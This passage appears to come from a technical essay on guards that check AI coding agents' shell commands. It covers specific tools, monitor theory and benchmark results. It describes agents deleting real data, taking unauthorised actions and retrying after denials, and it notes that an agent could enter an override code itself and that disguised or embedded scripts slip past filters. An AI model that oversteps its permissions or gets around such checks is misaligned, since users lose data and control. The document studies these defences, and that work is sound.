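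The tool dcg has the widest list, with more than 50 rule packs for databases, cloud providers, backup tools and other services. Emanuel and Gordon list four packs as active by default, for the file system, Git, the database PostgreSQL and the container tool Docker. Users can switch on the others or write their own. The optional Railway pack covers requests to Railway's API that delete volumes, as in the PocketOS loss. The optional Terraform pack covers `terraform destroy`, which deleted Grigorev's course platform, but its description does not include a plain `terraform apply`, the command in the staging example.

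CC Safety Net blocks destructive Git commands, `rm -rf` on dangerous targets and scripts piped straight from the internet into a shell. According to *cc-safety-net* (kenryu, 2026), the tool also blocks access to secrets such as SSH keys, both from the shell and through the agent's file tools. *Destructive Command Defence in Depth* is therefore wrong or out of date in claiming that no hook inspects anything except shell commands. Optional rulebooks add rules for Terraform and three cloud providers, and a team can share its policy through the project's repository.

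Fence uses a built-in set of rules to deny clearly catastrophic commands, prompt the user about commands that may be legitimate and ignore the rest. Users can add rules or change the verdict of existing ones. The rules are still a list, so hoop.dev goes too far in saying there is "no denylist to evade" because Fence parses what a command does. hoop.dev's own example of a custom rule denies `terraform destroy` by matching text. Parsing helps each rule cover more spellings of a command, but it does not add commands missing from the list.

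### Scripts inside commands

A shell command can contain a short program in another language. For example, `python -c` runs the Python code that follows it, but a filter that parses only shell syntax treats the command as a harmless-looking call to `python` with a text argument.

Emanuel and Gordon describe three stages that dcg uses to check for embedded scripts. First, dcg searches the command for signs of a script, and if it finds none, it skips the other two stages. Otherwise it extracts the script, up to limits of 1 MB and 10,000 lines. It then parses the script as code in its own language and looks for calls that delete files. If the script is a shell script, dcg also applies the full check to each command in it.

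The other tools inspect commands less thoroughly or publish less detail. CC Safety Net follows up to ten levels of nesting, according to *Destructive Command Defence in Depth*. Codex's check extracts plain commands from a call that starts a second shell, as the *core* change shows. Claude Code applies deny and ask rules to commands nested in loops and other shell constructs, but its file rules do not cover a Python script that opens files itself. hoop.dev mentions a rule for scripts piped from the network.

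All of this applies only to scripts written in the command itself. When a command runs a script stored in a file, the command's text contains the file's name but not the script's instructions.

### When the filter cannot decide

By default, dcg fails open. If it cannot parse an embedded script or reaches its limit of 200 milliseconds per command, it allows the command and issues a warning. Emanuel and Gordon argue that blocking a legitimate command is more disruptive than missing a dangerous one. When dcg skips the full analysis of a script, it still checks for a short list of critical patterns. Users can also set dcg to block a command when its analysis of an embedded script fails.

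Fence fails open too, because hoop.dev holds that a guardrail must never make the agent unusable. CC Safety Net has a strict mode that blocks commands it cannot parse, according to *Destructive Command Defence in Depth*. If the configuration file for kenryu's tool is broken, the tool returns to safe defaults, so a typing error does not switch off the protection. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user about any command that its built-in analysis cannot fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

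| Guard | Where the rules come from | Scripts inside a command | When it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| dcg | More than 50 packs, four of them on by default, plus the user's own | Extracts and parses them | Allows by default |
| CC Safety Net | Built-in rules, optional rulebooks, the user's own | Checks nested shells and several languages | Blocks in strict mode |
| Fence | Built-in pack, the user's own | Has a rule for scripts piped from the network | Allows |
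| Codex built-in check | Short list in the source code | Checks plain commands inside a second shell | Other approval settings and the sandbox still apply |
| Claude Code built-in checks | User's rules and approvals, built-in lists | Checks nested shell commands | Asks in Manual mode |

A filter that fails open allows commands it cannot parse. Blocking them all would cause many interruptions for each loss it prevented, but one missed command can do far more harm than all those interruptions together. Failing open is reasonable when a developer is watching and has backups. *Destructive Command Defence in Depth* recommends failing closed for unattended jobs, where nobody can catch what the filter misses. That seems right, because someone can usually rerun a blocked job the next morning but may not be able to recover deleted data.

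The documentation cannot show how well any of these tools works. A list of 50 packs records the commands its developers thought of, but it gives no detection or false-positive rate, which only a test on labelled commands can supply. Emanuel and Gordon's figure of less than a millisecond per command, hoop.dev's "near-zero false positives" and kenryu's assurance that wrapping a command does not hide it are the makers' own claims. CC Safety Net's 148,000 downloads a month indicate demand but do not measure accuracy.

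### Deletion inside the sandbox

By default, Codex's sandbox allows writing only inside the project folder, as Claude Code's does, and also blocks network access, according to OpenAI. Within these limits, the standard preset lets Codex run commands in the project folder automatically.

Write permission also lets an agent delete files, which it needs to do when renaming a module, switching branches or rebuilding a program. The sandbox therefore lets `rm -rf build` run, and would also let `rm -rf src` delete the source code. Version control can restore committed files, but not work done since the last commit.

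When Claude Code's sandbox is on, sandboxed shell commands usually run without a prompt by default, even if the user has a general rule to ask before every shell command. A rule to ask before a particular command, such as `Bash(git push *)`, still triggers a prompt. A user who relies on the sandbox but wants to confirm deletions inside the project therefore needs a separate ask rule for `rm`, or a filter.

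### What the agent does after a denial

When dcg blocks `git reset --hard`, it returns a message explaining that the command destroys uncommitted changes and suggesting `git stash` first, which saves those changes so that the user can restore them. The model receives this message as the result of its failed command and can try the suggestion without waiting for a person. If the agent only needs a clean working folder, `git stash` is enough. After a refusal with no explanation or suggestion, the model may try another command that deletes the same changes.

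Claude Code treats a person's refusal in a similar way. If the user answers "No" without a comment, the agent usually stops. If the user adds a comment, the harness passes it to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the agent continues. A suggested alternative plausibly keeps agents working safely more often than a plain refusal does, but this is a design argument, not a measured result.

When dcg blocks a command, its message includes a short code that the user can enter to allow the command once. An agent that received the code could enter it itself, just as it can type the "yes" that Terraform requires. On Codex, Emanuel and Gordon leave the instructions for using the code out of the text sent to the model.

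## What theory says a check before execution can decide

Developers can close some of the gaps in these tools by adding a rule. Other gaps remain however good the rules are, and computer scientists explained most of those decades before coding agents existed.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a component for this purpose called a reference monitor. It checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required that programs be unable to tamper with the monitor, that it run on every reference, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

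He then applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even while working on a user's behalf. The operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, so it could not itself serve as the monitor.

In the staging example, a command guard has the same weakness as the Honeywell hardware, because it does not check the requests that Terraform sends to the cloud provider. The provider's permission check is much closer to a reference monitor, because every deletion of a cloud resource has to pass through it.

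Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls the second requirement complete mediation. It also advises designers to list what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. A mistake in a list of permitted actions tends to block something harmless, which users soon notice, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed for a long time. There are exceptions, such as Codex's list of safe commands, which let some branch deletions run until a user complained. Despite the tutorial's advice, most command filters, including dcg, rely mainly on lists of forbidden commands.

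Saltzer and Schroeder would probably class many of these filters as mistake prevention, which they exclude from their definition of protection. A filter that only prevents mistakes can still be useful, because most of the losses described earlier resulted from mistakes.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that sees every step cannot enforce every rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 what is possible for monitors that watch a program and halt it when its next step would break the rule. Such a monitor knows the past steps and the proposed one, but not the future. Schneider treats an execution $\sigma$ as a sequence of steps and a rule as a test $p$ that an execution passes or fails. An enforceable rule has to meet three conditions:

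1. Each execution passes or fails on its own, whatever else the program might have done in other executions.
2. If a finite execution $\tau$ fails, every continuation of it fails too: $\neg p(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg p(\tau\sigma)$ for all $\sigma$.
3. If an execution fails, it has already failed after some finite number of steps: $\neg p(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i\; \neg p(\sigma[..i])$, where $\sigma[..i]$ is its first $i$ steps.

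Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. Each forbids some bad event that happens at a definite moment and that nothing later can repair. "The agent eventually shuts down every test server it starts" is not a safety property. The agent might still shut the server down later, so the monitor never has grounds to halt it.

"No unapproved deletion" is a safety property. For a resource $r$, let $D_r(i)$ be the number of deletions of $r$ in the first $i$ steps, and $A_r(i)$ the number of approvals to delete $r$ in those steps. If each approval covers one deletion, the rule is

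$$D_r(i) \le A_r(i) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ and } i.$$

Suppose the developer approves deleting the staging database, and the agent deletes it and then tries to delete production. At that third step, $D$ for production would be 1 while $A$ is 0, so the monitor halts the agent before the deletion runs. An approval at step four would not change the count at step three. The monitor needs only two counters for each resource.

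The difficulty for a command guard is recognising a deletion, because a command can cause one without naming it. Schneider describes the same problem with a rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its writer has identified every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to gates that check an agent's tool calls before they run. These gates, too, can enforce only safety properties, and the proof assumes that they receive correct answers to questions about each action, such as whether an email contains personal data. If a fallible judge supplies the answers, the information it has limits its accuracy. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that for any given information and any tolerated share of missed violations,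 there is a lowest achievable false-positive rate. No rule or combination of judges using the same information can go below it.

`terraform apply` is an extreme case because its text is the same whether the plan is harmless or destructive. A guard that receives only the text can block every such command, none of them, or a random share. If it blocks 70% at random, it stops 70% of the dangerous commands and 70% of the harmless ones. Using a better model to judge the text would not improve these figures, but letting the guard read the plan could.

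Ray's limit assumes that the guard's verdicts do not affect what the agent proposes next, but an agent whose command is denied usually tries something else. A test on recorded commands therefore cannot fully predict how a guard will perform with a live agent.

### Replacing an action instead of refusing it

A monitor can also change what a program does. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares monitors that can only halt a program with monitors that can drop single actions, insert new ones, or do both. The last kind, called an edit automaton, could drop `rm -rf build` and insert a command that moves `build` to a folder it can be restored from.

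The comparison judges monitors on soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if the actions it lets out always obey the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any sequence that already obeyed the rule. An edit automaton can meet both criteria for any rule on finite executions. It holds back every action until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases all the held actions.

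This method does not suit a coding agent, which usually needs the output of one command before it can choose the next. For such programs, Ligatti and colleagues require the monitor to release each permitted action before processing the next one. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of monitor can enforce the safety properties and no others. Ray similarly proves that letting a gate substitute actions does not enable it to enforce any more rules.

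Moving a folder instead of deleting it therefore doesn't let a guard enforce new rules, but it does let the user restore the folder if the guard misjudges a deletion. Railway's 48-hour undo period does the same for volumes. However, moving a file or folder doesn't always do what the user asked. It frees no disk space, and it is the wrong response when a user wants a file of leaked passwords gone.

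Another approach lets the command run but holds back its effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The monitor records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system to read, write or delete) and holds its network requests at a proxy. It then applies the policy to these observed effects and either keeps the changes or discards them.

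### Rice's theorem and arbitrary scripts

If a command runs a script, a filter could read the script and try to work out whether it deletes anything. No method can always get this right, because of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under Rice's theorem, if a property of what programs compute is non-trivial, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

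No filter can always determine whether a script will delete a given folder, such as `build`. Suppose one could. Take any program that deletes nothing, and add a final line that deletes `build`. The new script deletes the folder if and only if the original program finishes, so the filter could determine whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. For example, the original program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. To classify the new script correctly, the filter would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

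A filter can still be right about most scripts despite the theorem. A three-line script that empties a named folder is easy to judge, and agents rarely write scripts that search for solutions to number theory problems. In practice, ordinary obstacles probably matter more, such as a script that reads the folder's name from a settings file. Theorems of this kind limit what is possible, but they don't show how often filters fail on the commands that agents propose.

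Rice's theorem also applies only to prediction. A monitor that watches the running script can wait for the system call that deletes the folder and refuse it then. Ligatti and colleagues cite work by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider showing that analysis before execution can enforce only decidable properties of programs, while a run-time monitor that also has the program's text can enforce those and others.

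### Blocking too much on purpose

Defenders of filters reasonably reply to Rice's theorem that a filter will miss no deletions if it denies every script it cannot prove harmless, though it may also deny harmless ones. Schneider's theory supports this, because a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one. Ligatti and colleagues call this conservative enforcement. The monitor is sound but not necessarily transparent, and in the extreme case it lets nothing run.

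Blocking all code that nobody has proved harmless would disrupt much of a coding agent's work, such as running test suites, build tools and package installers. Suppose 300 of an agent's 1,000 commands start such programs, and one of them would delete something valuable. Blocking all 300 prevents that loss but also stops 299 legitimate commands. Saltzer and Schroeder advise making protection easy enough that people use it routinely. A developer who has to deal with 299 needless blocks will probably switch the filter off, which would let the dangerous command run.

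A cautious monitor blocks less harmless work when it can observe effects. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, even if none did. Sistla and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks that combine ordinary software tasks with attacks. Tether wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on one and 5.0% on the other, and it stopped every attack that counted as in scope. That scope excludes actions Tether cannot trace in detail, such as database queries, which it can only block altogether, so it would be of limited help with a case like the Prisma loss.

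### Four limits of filtering by pattern

Different commands can have the same effect, which is the first limit on a filter that judges a command by its text. For example, `ls -la`, `ls -al` and a few lines of Python can all list the files in a folder. A filter that parses shell options can treat the first two as equal, and benchmarks can measure how much this parsing improves the filter. But the filter must also analyse Python code to recognise the third. Infinitely many programs can produce any given effect, so no finite list of patterns covers them all.

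The same command text can also have different effects at different times. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs the identical upload command again. The monitor should allow the first upload and deny the second. Similarly, what `rm -rf build` deletes depends on the current folder, and what Grigorev's `terraform destroy` deleted depended on the state file.

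A command's effects can also come from programs it starts. `npm test` runs whatever the project's settings define as its tests, and those tests may start further programs. A filter could follow the chain for a few steps, but at some point it reaches code it cannot analyse. The reset of the live database happened inside Prisma, after any check on the command would have finished.

Finally, a monitor cannot tell from a command's text whether anyone wanted its effect. Even a complete record of system calls would be the same for a wanted deletion and a mistaken one. Sistla and colleagues accept a similar limit. They argue that if an attack breaks no rule about how data may flow, no formal guardrail can prevent it without also blocking useful work. In the rule $D_r(i) \le A_r(i)$, the missing information is $A_r$, the number of approvals. A one-time authorisation token can supply it by turning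 an approval into something the monitor can check.

| Limit | What better parsing can do | Other controls that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Different texts, same effect | Remove differences in spelling, quoting and option order | A sandbox or provider permissions, which apply however the command is written |
| Same text, different effects | Resolve paths against the current folder | A check on the tool's plan or on the current state |
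| Effects in other programs | Read scripts contained in the command | A sandbox, a monitor of system calls or provider permissions |
| Unknown whether the effect was wanted | Nothing | Approval of the exact action |

### The gap between check and use

A correct verdict from the guard can become wrong before the command runs. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. In the staging example, suppose the agent's edit removes only the staging database and a colleague makes the encryption change separately.

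| Time | Event | What `terraform apply` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Terraform computes a plan | Staging |
| 10:02 | The developer reads the plan and approves `terraform apply` | Staging |
| 10:05 | The colleague's encryption change arrives in the same folder | Staging and production |
| 10:06 | The agent runs `terraform apply`, which computes a new plan and carries it out | Staging and production |

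A developer can read a plan correctly and approve it, yet the command may carry out a different one if the situation changes before it runs. A hook's check takes milliseconds, which leaves little time for anything to change. Asking a person is more cautious, but it can stretch the time between the check and execution to minutes or hours, making such a change more likely.

Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A saved permission rule in Claude Code is such a result. If a user permanently allows `npm test`, the rule still applies after someone changes what the project's tests do.

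An agent's own information can also be outdated when it acts. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies cases in which an agent checks a file or a server's reply, something changes it, and the agent then acts as if it were unchanged. Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark of 66 tasks and tested three countermeasures: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools. With all three together, the rate of such vulnerabilities in the agent's runs fell only from 12% to 8%.

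There is little other research on this gap in agents. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only one other paper on it. That paper is about browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent plans a click but before it clicks.

Tether narrows the gap for local files because it keeps only changes it has checked. For a cloud database, a guard can recheck an approval's preconditions just before the command runs, but something could still change between that check and the deletion unless the provider checks and deletes in a single step.

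## Benchmark tests of command filters

Researchers test filters by labelling shell commands as dangerous or harmless and counting how often a filter gets them wrong. Liu and colleagues published an unusually detailed test of this kind in July 2026 for their filter CARE, which does not see the user's request.

### How CARE scores a command

CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form. It removes wrappers such as a second shell, tidies the quoting and decodes some disguised text, all without running anything. It then gives the result four scores from 0 to 1:

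- The meaning score ($s_{\text{sem}}$) depends on the program and its options. A list of about 250 programs sorts them into classes, from read-only tools such as `ls` (0) through network transfers (0.40) to destructive commands (1.00). A program missing from the list gets 0.35.
- The path score ($s_{\text{path}}$) depends on where the command acts. Reading a file in `/etc`, where Linux keeps system settings, scores 0.10, while writing there scores 0.70. Ordinary files in the project score 0.
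- The pattern score ($s_{\text{pat}}$) comes from 139 rules for known risky commands. Most are based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, or GTFOBins, a public list of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse. The developers wrote the other 16 themselves, and those count for less.
- The structure score ($s_{\text{struct}}$) is high for risky syntax, such as piping text straight into a shell.

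A weighted sum combines the four:

$$\text{score} = 0.3\,s_{\text{sem}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{path}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{pat}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{struct}}$$

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15, denies one that scores 0.35 or more, and issues a warning for scores in between. It then denies the command anyway if one piece of evidence is strong enough, for example if the command belongs to the destructive class or touches stored passwords. Only the remaining warnings go to a language model, which is prompted to answer "dangerous" when in doubt.

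Liu and colleagues report the scores for `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`, which copies a project's build folder to another computer. The command scores 0.40 for meaning because it is a network transfer, and 0.75 for patterns because it matches a rule about copying between machines. Its other two scores are 0.

$$0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.345$$

That is just inside the warning band. No single piece of evidence is strong enough for a denial, so CARE sends the command to the language model, which classifies it as safe, and CARE lets it run. If the pattern score had been 0.77 (an illustrative value), the total would have been 0.351, and CARE would have blocked a routine copy without sending it to the model. Liu and colleagues describe the score as an auditable heuristic, not a probability.

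If CARE's list of programs lacks `terraform` and the other three scores are 0, the formula gives `terraform apply` a score of 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, and CARE allows the command.

### Results on the main test

The main test has 549 commands, of which 220 are dangerous. Of the dangerous commands, 137 come from Atomic Red Team, a library of small tests that imitate attackers' techniques. Another 71 come from RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky code for testing agents, and Liu and colleagues added 12 well-known attacks. Of the 329 harmless commands, 299 come from NL2Bash, which pairs shell commands with English descriptions, and 30 are everyday developer commands such as installing a package.

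Liu and colleagues tuned CARE on 1,313 other commands. They kept commands built from the same template together in either the tuning set or the test set, so that CARE would not be tested on near copies of commands it had been tuned on.

| Guard | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| List of 22 patterns | 17.27% | 0% |
| OpenClaw4Layer, a four-layer rule-based filter | 57.27% | 0.30% |
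| Language-model judge | 67.27% | 11.25% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier from IBM | 82.27% | 45.90% |
| CARE, rules only | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| CARE with its language model | 75.91% | 0.91% |

CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands and blocked 3 of the 329 harmless ones. Granite Guardian caught more, but it blocked nearly half of the harmless commands, which would make an agent almost unusable.

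The language model contributed little here. The rules produced 117 warnings, and strong evidence settled 94 of them. The model classified the other 23 and released three, all harmless `rsync` copies. These three account for the whole drop in false positives from 1.82% to 0.91%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

The baselines were also rather weak. Liu and colleagues wrote the 22 patterns themselves, and their OpenClaw4Layer reimplements a published design. Granite Guardian is a general safety classifier that was not built for shell commands.

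CARE's lead nearly disappears for destructive commands, which make up 26 of the 220. Granite Guardian caught 24 of them, CARE 23, the language-model judge and OpenClaw4Layer 22 each, and the 22 patterns 13. Much of CARE's overall lead comes from other categories, such as commands that expose credentials. With only 26 examples, CARE's true detection rate for destructive commands of this kind could plausibly be from about 71% to 96%.

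### Which parts of CARE matter

Liu and colleagues also tested the rules-only version with one score removed at a time. Detection fell from 75.91% to 42.27% without the meaning score and to 52.73% without the path score. Removing the structure score lowered detection by less than three percentage points.

Removing the pattern rules lowered detection to 60.91% but cut the number of harmless commands blocked from six to one. The pattern rules therefore catch many attacks that the other scores miss, but also cause most of the false alarms.

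Reducing the lower threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised detection to 96.82%, but it also raised the false-positive rate to 23.10%. A likely reason is that a threshold of 0.10 blocks unknown programs, which score 0.105, and plain network transfers, which score 0.12. Of the 53 dangerous commands that CARE missed at 0.15, 46 scored between 0.10 and 0.15. If many of these involve programs missing from the list, a longer list might catch more of them without blocking so many harmless commands, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

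### Commands unlike those used for tuning

A filter's score on familiar commands can overstate its performance, so Liu and colleagues also ran tests on three other collections of dangerous commands. The first consists of GTFOBins entries for programs that were not used to write the rules. The second comes from Exploit-DB, an archive of published attack code. The third contains disguised versions of 50 dangerous commands. Each test included an equal number of harmless commands from a new sample of NL2Bash.

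Liu and colleagues report F1, which combines detection and false alarms in one score. The detection rates below are calculated from F1 and the published false-positive rates, shown in brackets.

| Collection | 22 patterns | Language-model judge | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTFOBins, 69 commands | 35% (0%) | 88% (23%) | 59% (13%) |
| Exploit-DB, 123 commands | 70% (2%) | 72% (22%) | 54% (8%) |
| Disguised commands, 250 | 39% (0.4%) | 98% (25%) | about 90% (12%) |

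On Exploit-DB, the 22 patterns did better than CARE on both measures. Liu and colleagues explain that published attack code often repeats stock phrases, which simple text matching catches. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, caught about as many disguised commands as CARE and blocked only 4.4% of the harmless ones. In the main test, however, it caught only 40% of the dangerous commands. No guard was best on every collection, so a single detection rate is weak evidence of how a filter will perform on other commands.

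CARE's false-positive rate also rose, from 0.91% to between 8% and 13%. Part of the increase is deliberate, because 170 of the 547 commands in the new harmless sample, such as those that delete temporary files, contain text that looks dangerous. But coding agents often delete temporary files, so the higher rate may be closer to what a developer would see during clean-up work.

### Effects on an agent's work and on attacks

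A false alarm does less harm if the agent finds another way to finish the task. Liu and colleagues tested this on 300 harmless shell tasks, giving the agent up to five turns for each. The agent solved 65.33% of the tasks without a guard and the same share with CARE, which denied four commands in total. It solved 57.67% with the language-model judge, which denied commands 176 times, and 49.33% with Granite Guardian, which did so 529 times.

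Four denials in roughly 510 turns is about 0.8%, close to CARE's false-positive rate in the main test. This makes that low rate more believable for simple tasks.

The attack test used 600 commands that the model Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote when asked for attacks. Liu and colleagues ran each command in an isolated container and counted those that got past the guard and succeeded. With no guard, 449 commands (74.83%) succeeded. The 22 patterns reduced the success rate only to 72.67%. CARE's rules alone reduced it to 37.33%, but the rate was 52.50% with the language model switched on.

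The model therefore let through 91 attacks that the rules would have stopped. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because Qwen3-Coder-30B was both the attacker and the judge. On the main test, the same judge released no dangerous commands. They advise using the rules alone where preventing harm matters most, and adding the model where false alarms are the bigger problem. Even the rules alone stopped only about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

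### When dangerous commands are rare

Dangerous commands make up 40% of the main test but probably far less of ordinary work, where most blocks could therefore be mistakes. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this argument to a paper on intrusion detection that Stefan Axelsson published in 2000. If $\pi$ is the share of commands that are dangerous, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

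$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

If 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, CARE catches about 8 of them (10 × 0.7591) and also blocks about 91 harmless commands (9,990 × 0.0091), so only about 8% of its blocks are correct. The table keeps CARE's detection rate at 75.91% and varies the share of dangerous commands and the false-positive rate.

| Dangerous commands per 10,000 | False-positive rate | Correct blocks | False alarms | Share of blocks that are correct |
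|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91% | 76 | 90 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.91% | 8 | 91 | 8% |
| 10 | 8.13%, as on Exploit-DB | 8 | 812 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.91% | 0.8 | 91 | 0.8% |

The first row is Liu and colleagues' own example. They say that the real share of dangerous commands cannot be determined from public collections, so all the shares in the table are assumptions. The false-positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on only three harmless commands that were blocked. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.6%. If 10 in 10,000 commands were dangerous, 20% of blocks would be correct at the lower rate and 3% at the higher rate.

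The same caution applies to the pattern list's false-positive rate of 0%. The list made no mistakes in 329 commands, but its true rate could still be almost 1%, and it blocked some harmless commands in two of the later tests.

Deployed security tools have had this problem. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious commands, reports far more false positives than expected, which it attributes to the rarity of real attacks. Evaluations of AI agents often fail to show the effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors of compromised or abnormal behaviour in records of agents' actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

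A filter that is wrong in 92% of its blocks can still be worth having. At 10 dangerous commands in 10,000, CARE would interrupt about one command in a hundred and raise 12 false alarms for every dangerous command it stopped. If each false alarm delays the agent by only a few seconds while it tries something else, saving a database justifies the delays. The false alarms are much harder to justify if a person has to answer every alarm.

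### AgentTrust and the authorship of the tests

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes another filter, with 170 pattern rules and a step that undoes common ways of disguising commands. It checks shell commands, file operations, network requests and database queries. Its verdicts are allow, warn, block and review, and an action with a warning still runs.

Yang tested it on 300 scenarios and later on another 630. The labels for the 300 follow a written procedure based on whether an action can be undone, how far it reaches and whether it involves credentials. Deleting `node_modules`, a folder of downloaded packages, is therefore labelled harmless, while deleting the root folder is labelled dangerous. This procedure suits destructive commands better than the CARE study's method, which labels a command mainly by the collection it came from.

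On the 630 scenarios, AgentTrust's rules missed 6.4% of the actions they should have blocked and flagged 2.1% of the harmless ones. These rates are much lower than CARE's, but the two tests used different actions and counted warnings differently. Yang counts a warning as a miss if the action should have been blocked and as a false positive if the action was harmless.

The test was also not independent of the rules, because Yang, the only author, labelled the 300 scenarios and used them to develop the rules. An early version with 22 rules judged 44.3% of the scenarios correctly, and the next version, with 68 rules, judged 94.0% correctly. This improvement may have come mainly from fitting the new rules to those scenarios.

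Yang wrote the 630 scenarios as a check on this, after fixing an earlier version of the rules. But when the filter missed something, Yang added a rule and kept the scenario in the test. Yang acknowledges that the result is not a test on unseen cases.

The CARE study is more independent because most of its commands come from public collections. However, MITRE ATT&CK supplied 92 of its 139 rules, and each Atomic Red Team test imitates a technique from the same catalogue. This overlap between the rules and the test probably doesn't explain most of the result, since detection fell only to 68.18% when Liu and colleagues removed the MITRE rules. The detection rates of 59% on GTFOBins and 54% on Exploit-DB are still a better guide to how CARE handles unfamiliar attacks.

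Yang also compared AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3, a general language model given a short safety prompt and no rules. In the 630 scenarios, DeepSeek-V3 missed only 1.7% of the actions it should have blocked, while AgentTrust's rules missed 6.4%. This contradicts Yang's claim that AgentTrust "dominates on every dimension". However, DeepSeek-V3 objected to slightly more harmless actions than the rules did (3.2%) and took over a second per action.

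Combining the two reduced the misses to 0.3% and raised the false-positive rate to 4.8%. The model in this combination could only make a verdict stricter, while CARE's model can only release commands that the rules have flagged. This difference helps explain why adding a model reduced misses in this study but let more attacks through in CARE's.

### A later test by another group

In October 2026, a separate group (Wu, Chen and colleagues, *Shall We Approve?*) included CARE in a test of whole tasks. They gave an agent ordinary development requests and checked whether it caused harm while carrying them out. They used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark by other researchers. In 174 of these, the danger is that the agent makes a mistake on a reasonable request, and 57 of those mistakes destroy files or data.

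The share of tasks that ended in harm ranged from 14.8% to 21.2% across six existing guards, including CARE. The group's own system, Caper, reduced it to 6.7%. Like Tether, Caper runs each command in isolation and then keeps or undoes its changes. Caper uses a container for isolation, and a language model decides whether to keep the changes by comparing the observed effects with the user's request.

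The gap was wider on a second benchmark, in which a harmless-looking command starts a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks is paired with a harmless task that has the same request and command, so a filter that checks only the command cannot tell them apart. The six existing guards let between 35.3% and 94.1% of the dangerous tasks end in harm, compared with 7.8% for Caper. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks.

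Wu and colleagues are not neutral either, because they built Caper and the second benchmark and corrected SABER's scoring. However, Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring. Each system attempted each task only once. Caper would also be of little use in the staging example, because Terraform needs network access and Caper's container has none.

### What single-command tests leave out

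The tests of CARE's detection rate and both AgentTrust benchmarks present one action at a time, without the conversation that led to it, so they cannot measure protection against a series of steps that look harmless individually but cause damage together. AgentTrust has a component that looks for such sequences, but switching it off changed neither accuracy nor the miss rate on Yang's benchmarks, because they contain no sequences.

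Leaving out the user's request also makes some labels arbitrary, because each command gets one label whether or not the user wanted its effect. Some judges receive the request as input, and testing them requires different data.

The largest gap in the benchmarks is in their coverage of honest mistakes. Most of the dangerous commands in the CARE tests imitate attacks that steal passwords, install hidden programs or gain extra rights. The agents that destroyed real data were using Terraform, Prisma or a hosting company's API for routine work. A filter could detect every attack in Atomic Red Team and still allow `prisma migrate diff` with the wrong database address.

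Researchers have begun to collect such mistakes. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives agents harmless tasks and records actions that the user never authorised. In one of its examples, three of four agents destroyed an old settings file. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of its harmless tasks, but the rate in ordinary work is probably lower because the tasks were designed to provoke such actions. Neither study measures how well filters stop these actions. Running a filter on the commands from these sessions, with labels for what the user had authorised, would test it on mistakes much closer to the ones that have destroyed real data.

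## Checks on the plan an infrastructure tool computes

As the staging example showed, a filter cannot detect deletions from the text `terraform apply`, because Terraform works out the changes only after the command starts. A guard that reads the resulting plan can detect both deletions before Terraform carries them out.

### How Terraform computes a plan

By default, Terraform computes a plan in three steps, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. It first reads the current settings of the real resources and updates its recorded state to match. It then compares that state with the configuration, meaning the files that the developer and the agent edit. Finally, it proposes the actions that would make the real resources match the files. In the staging example, the result is as follows:

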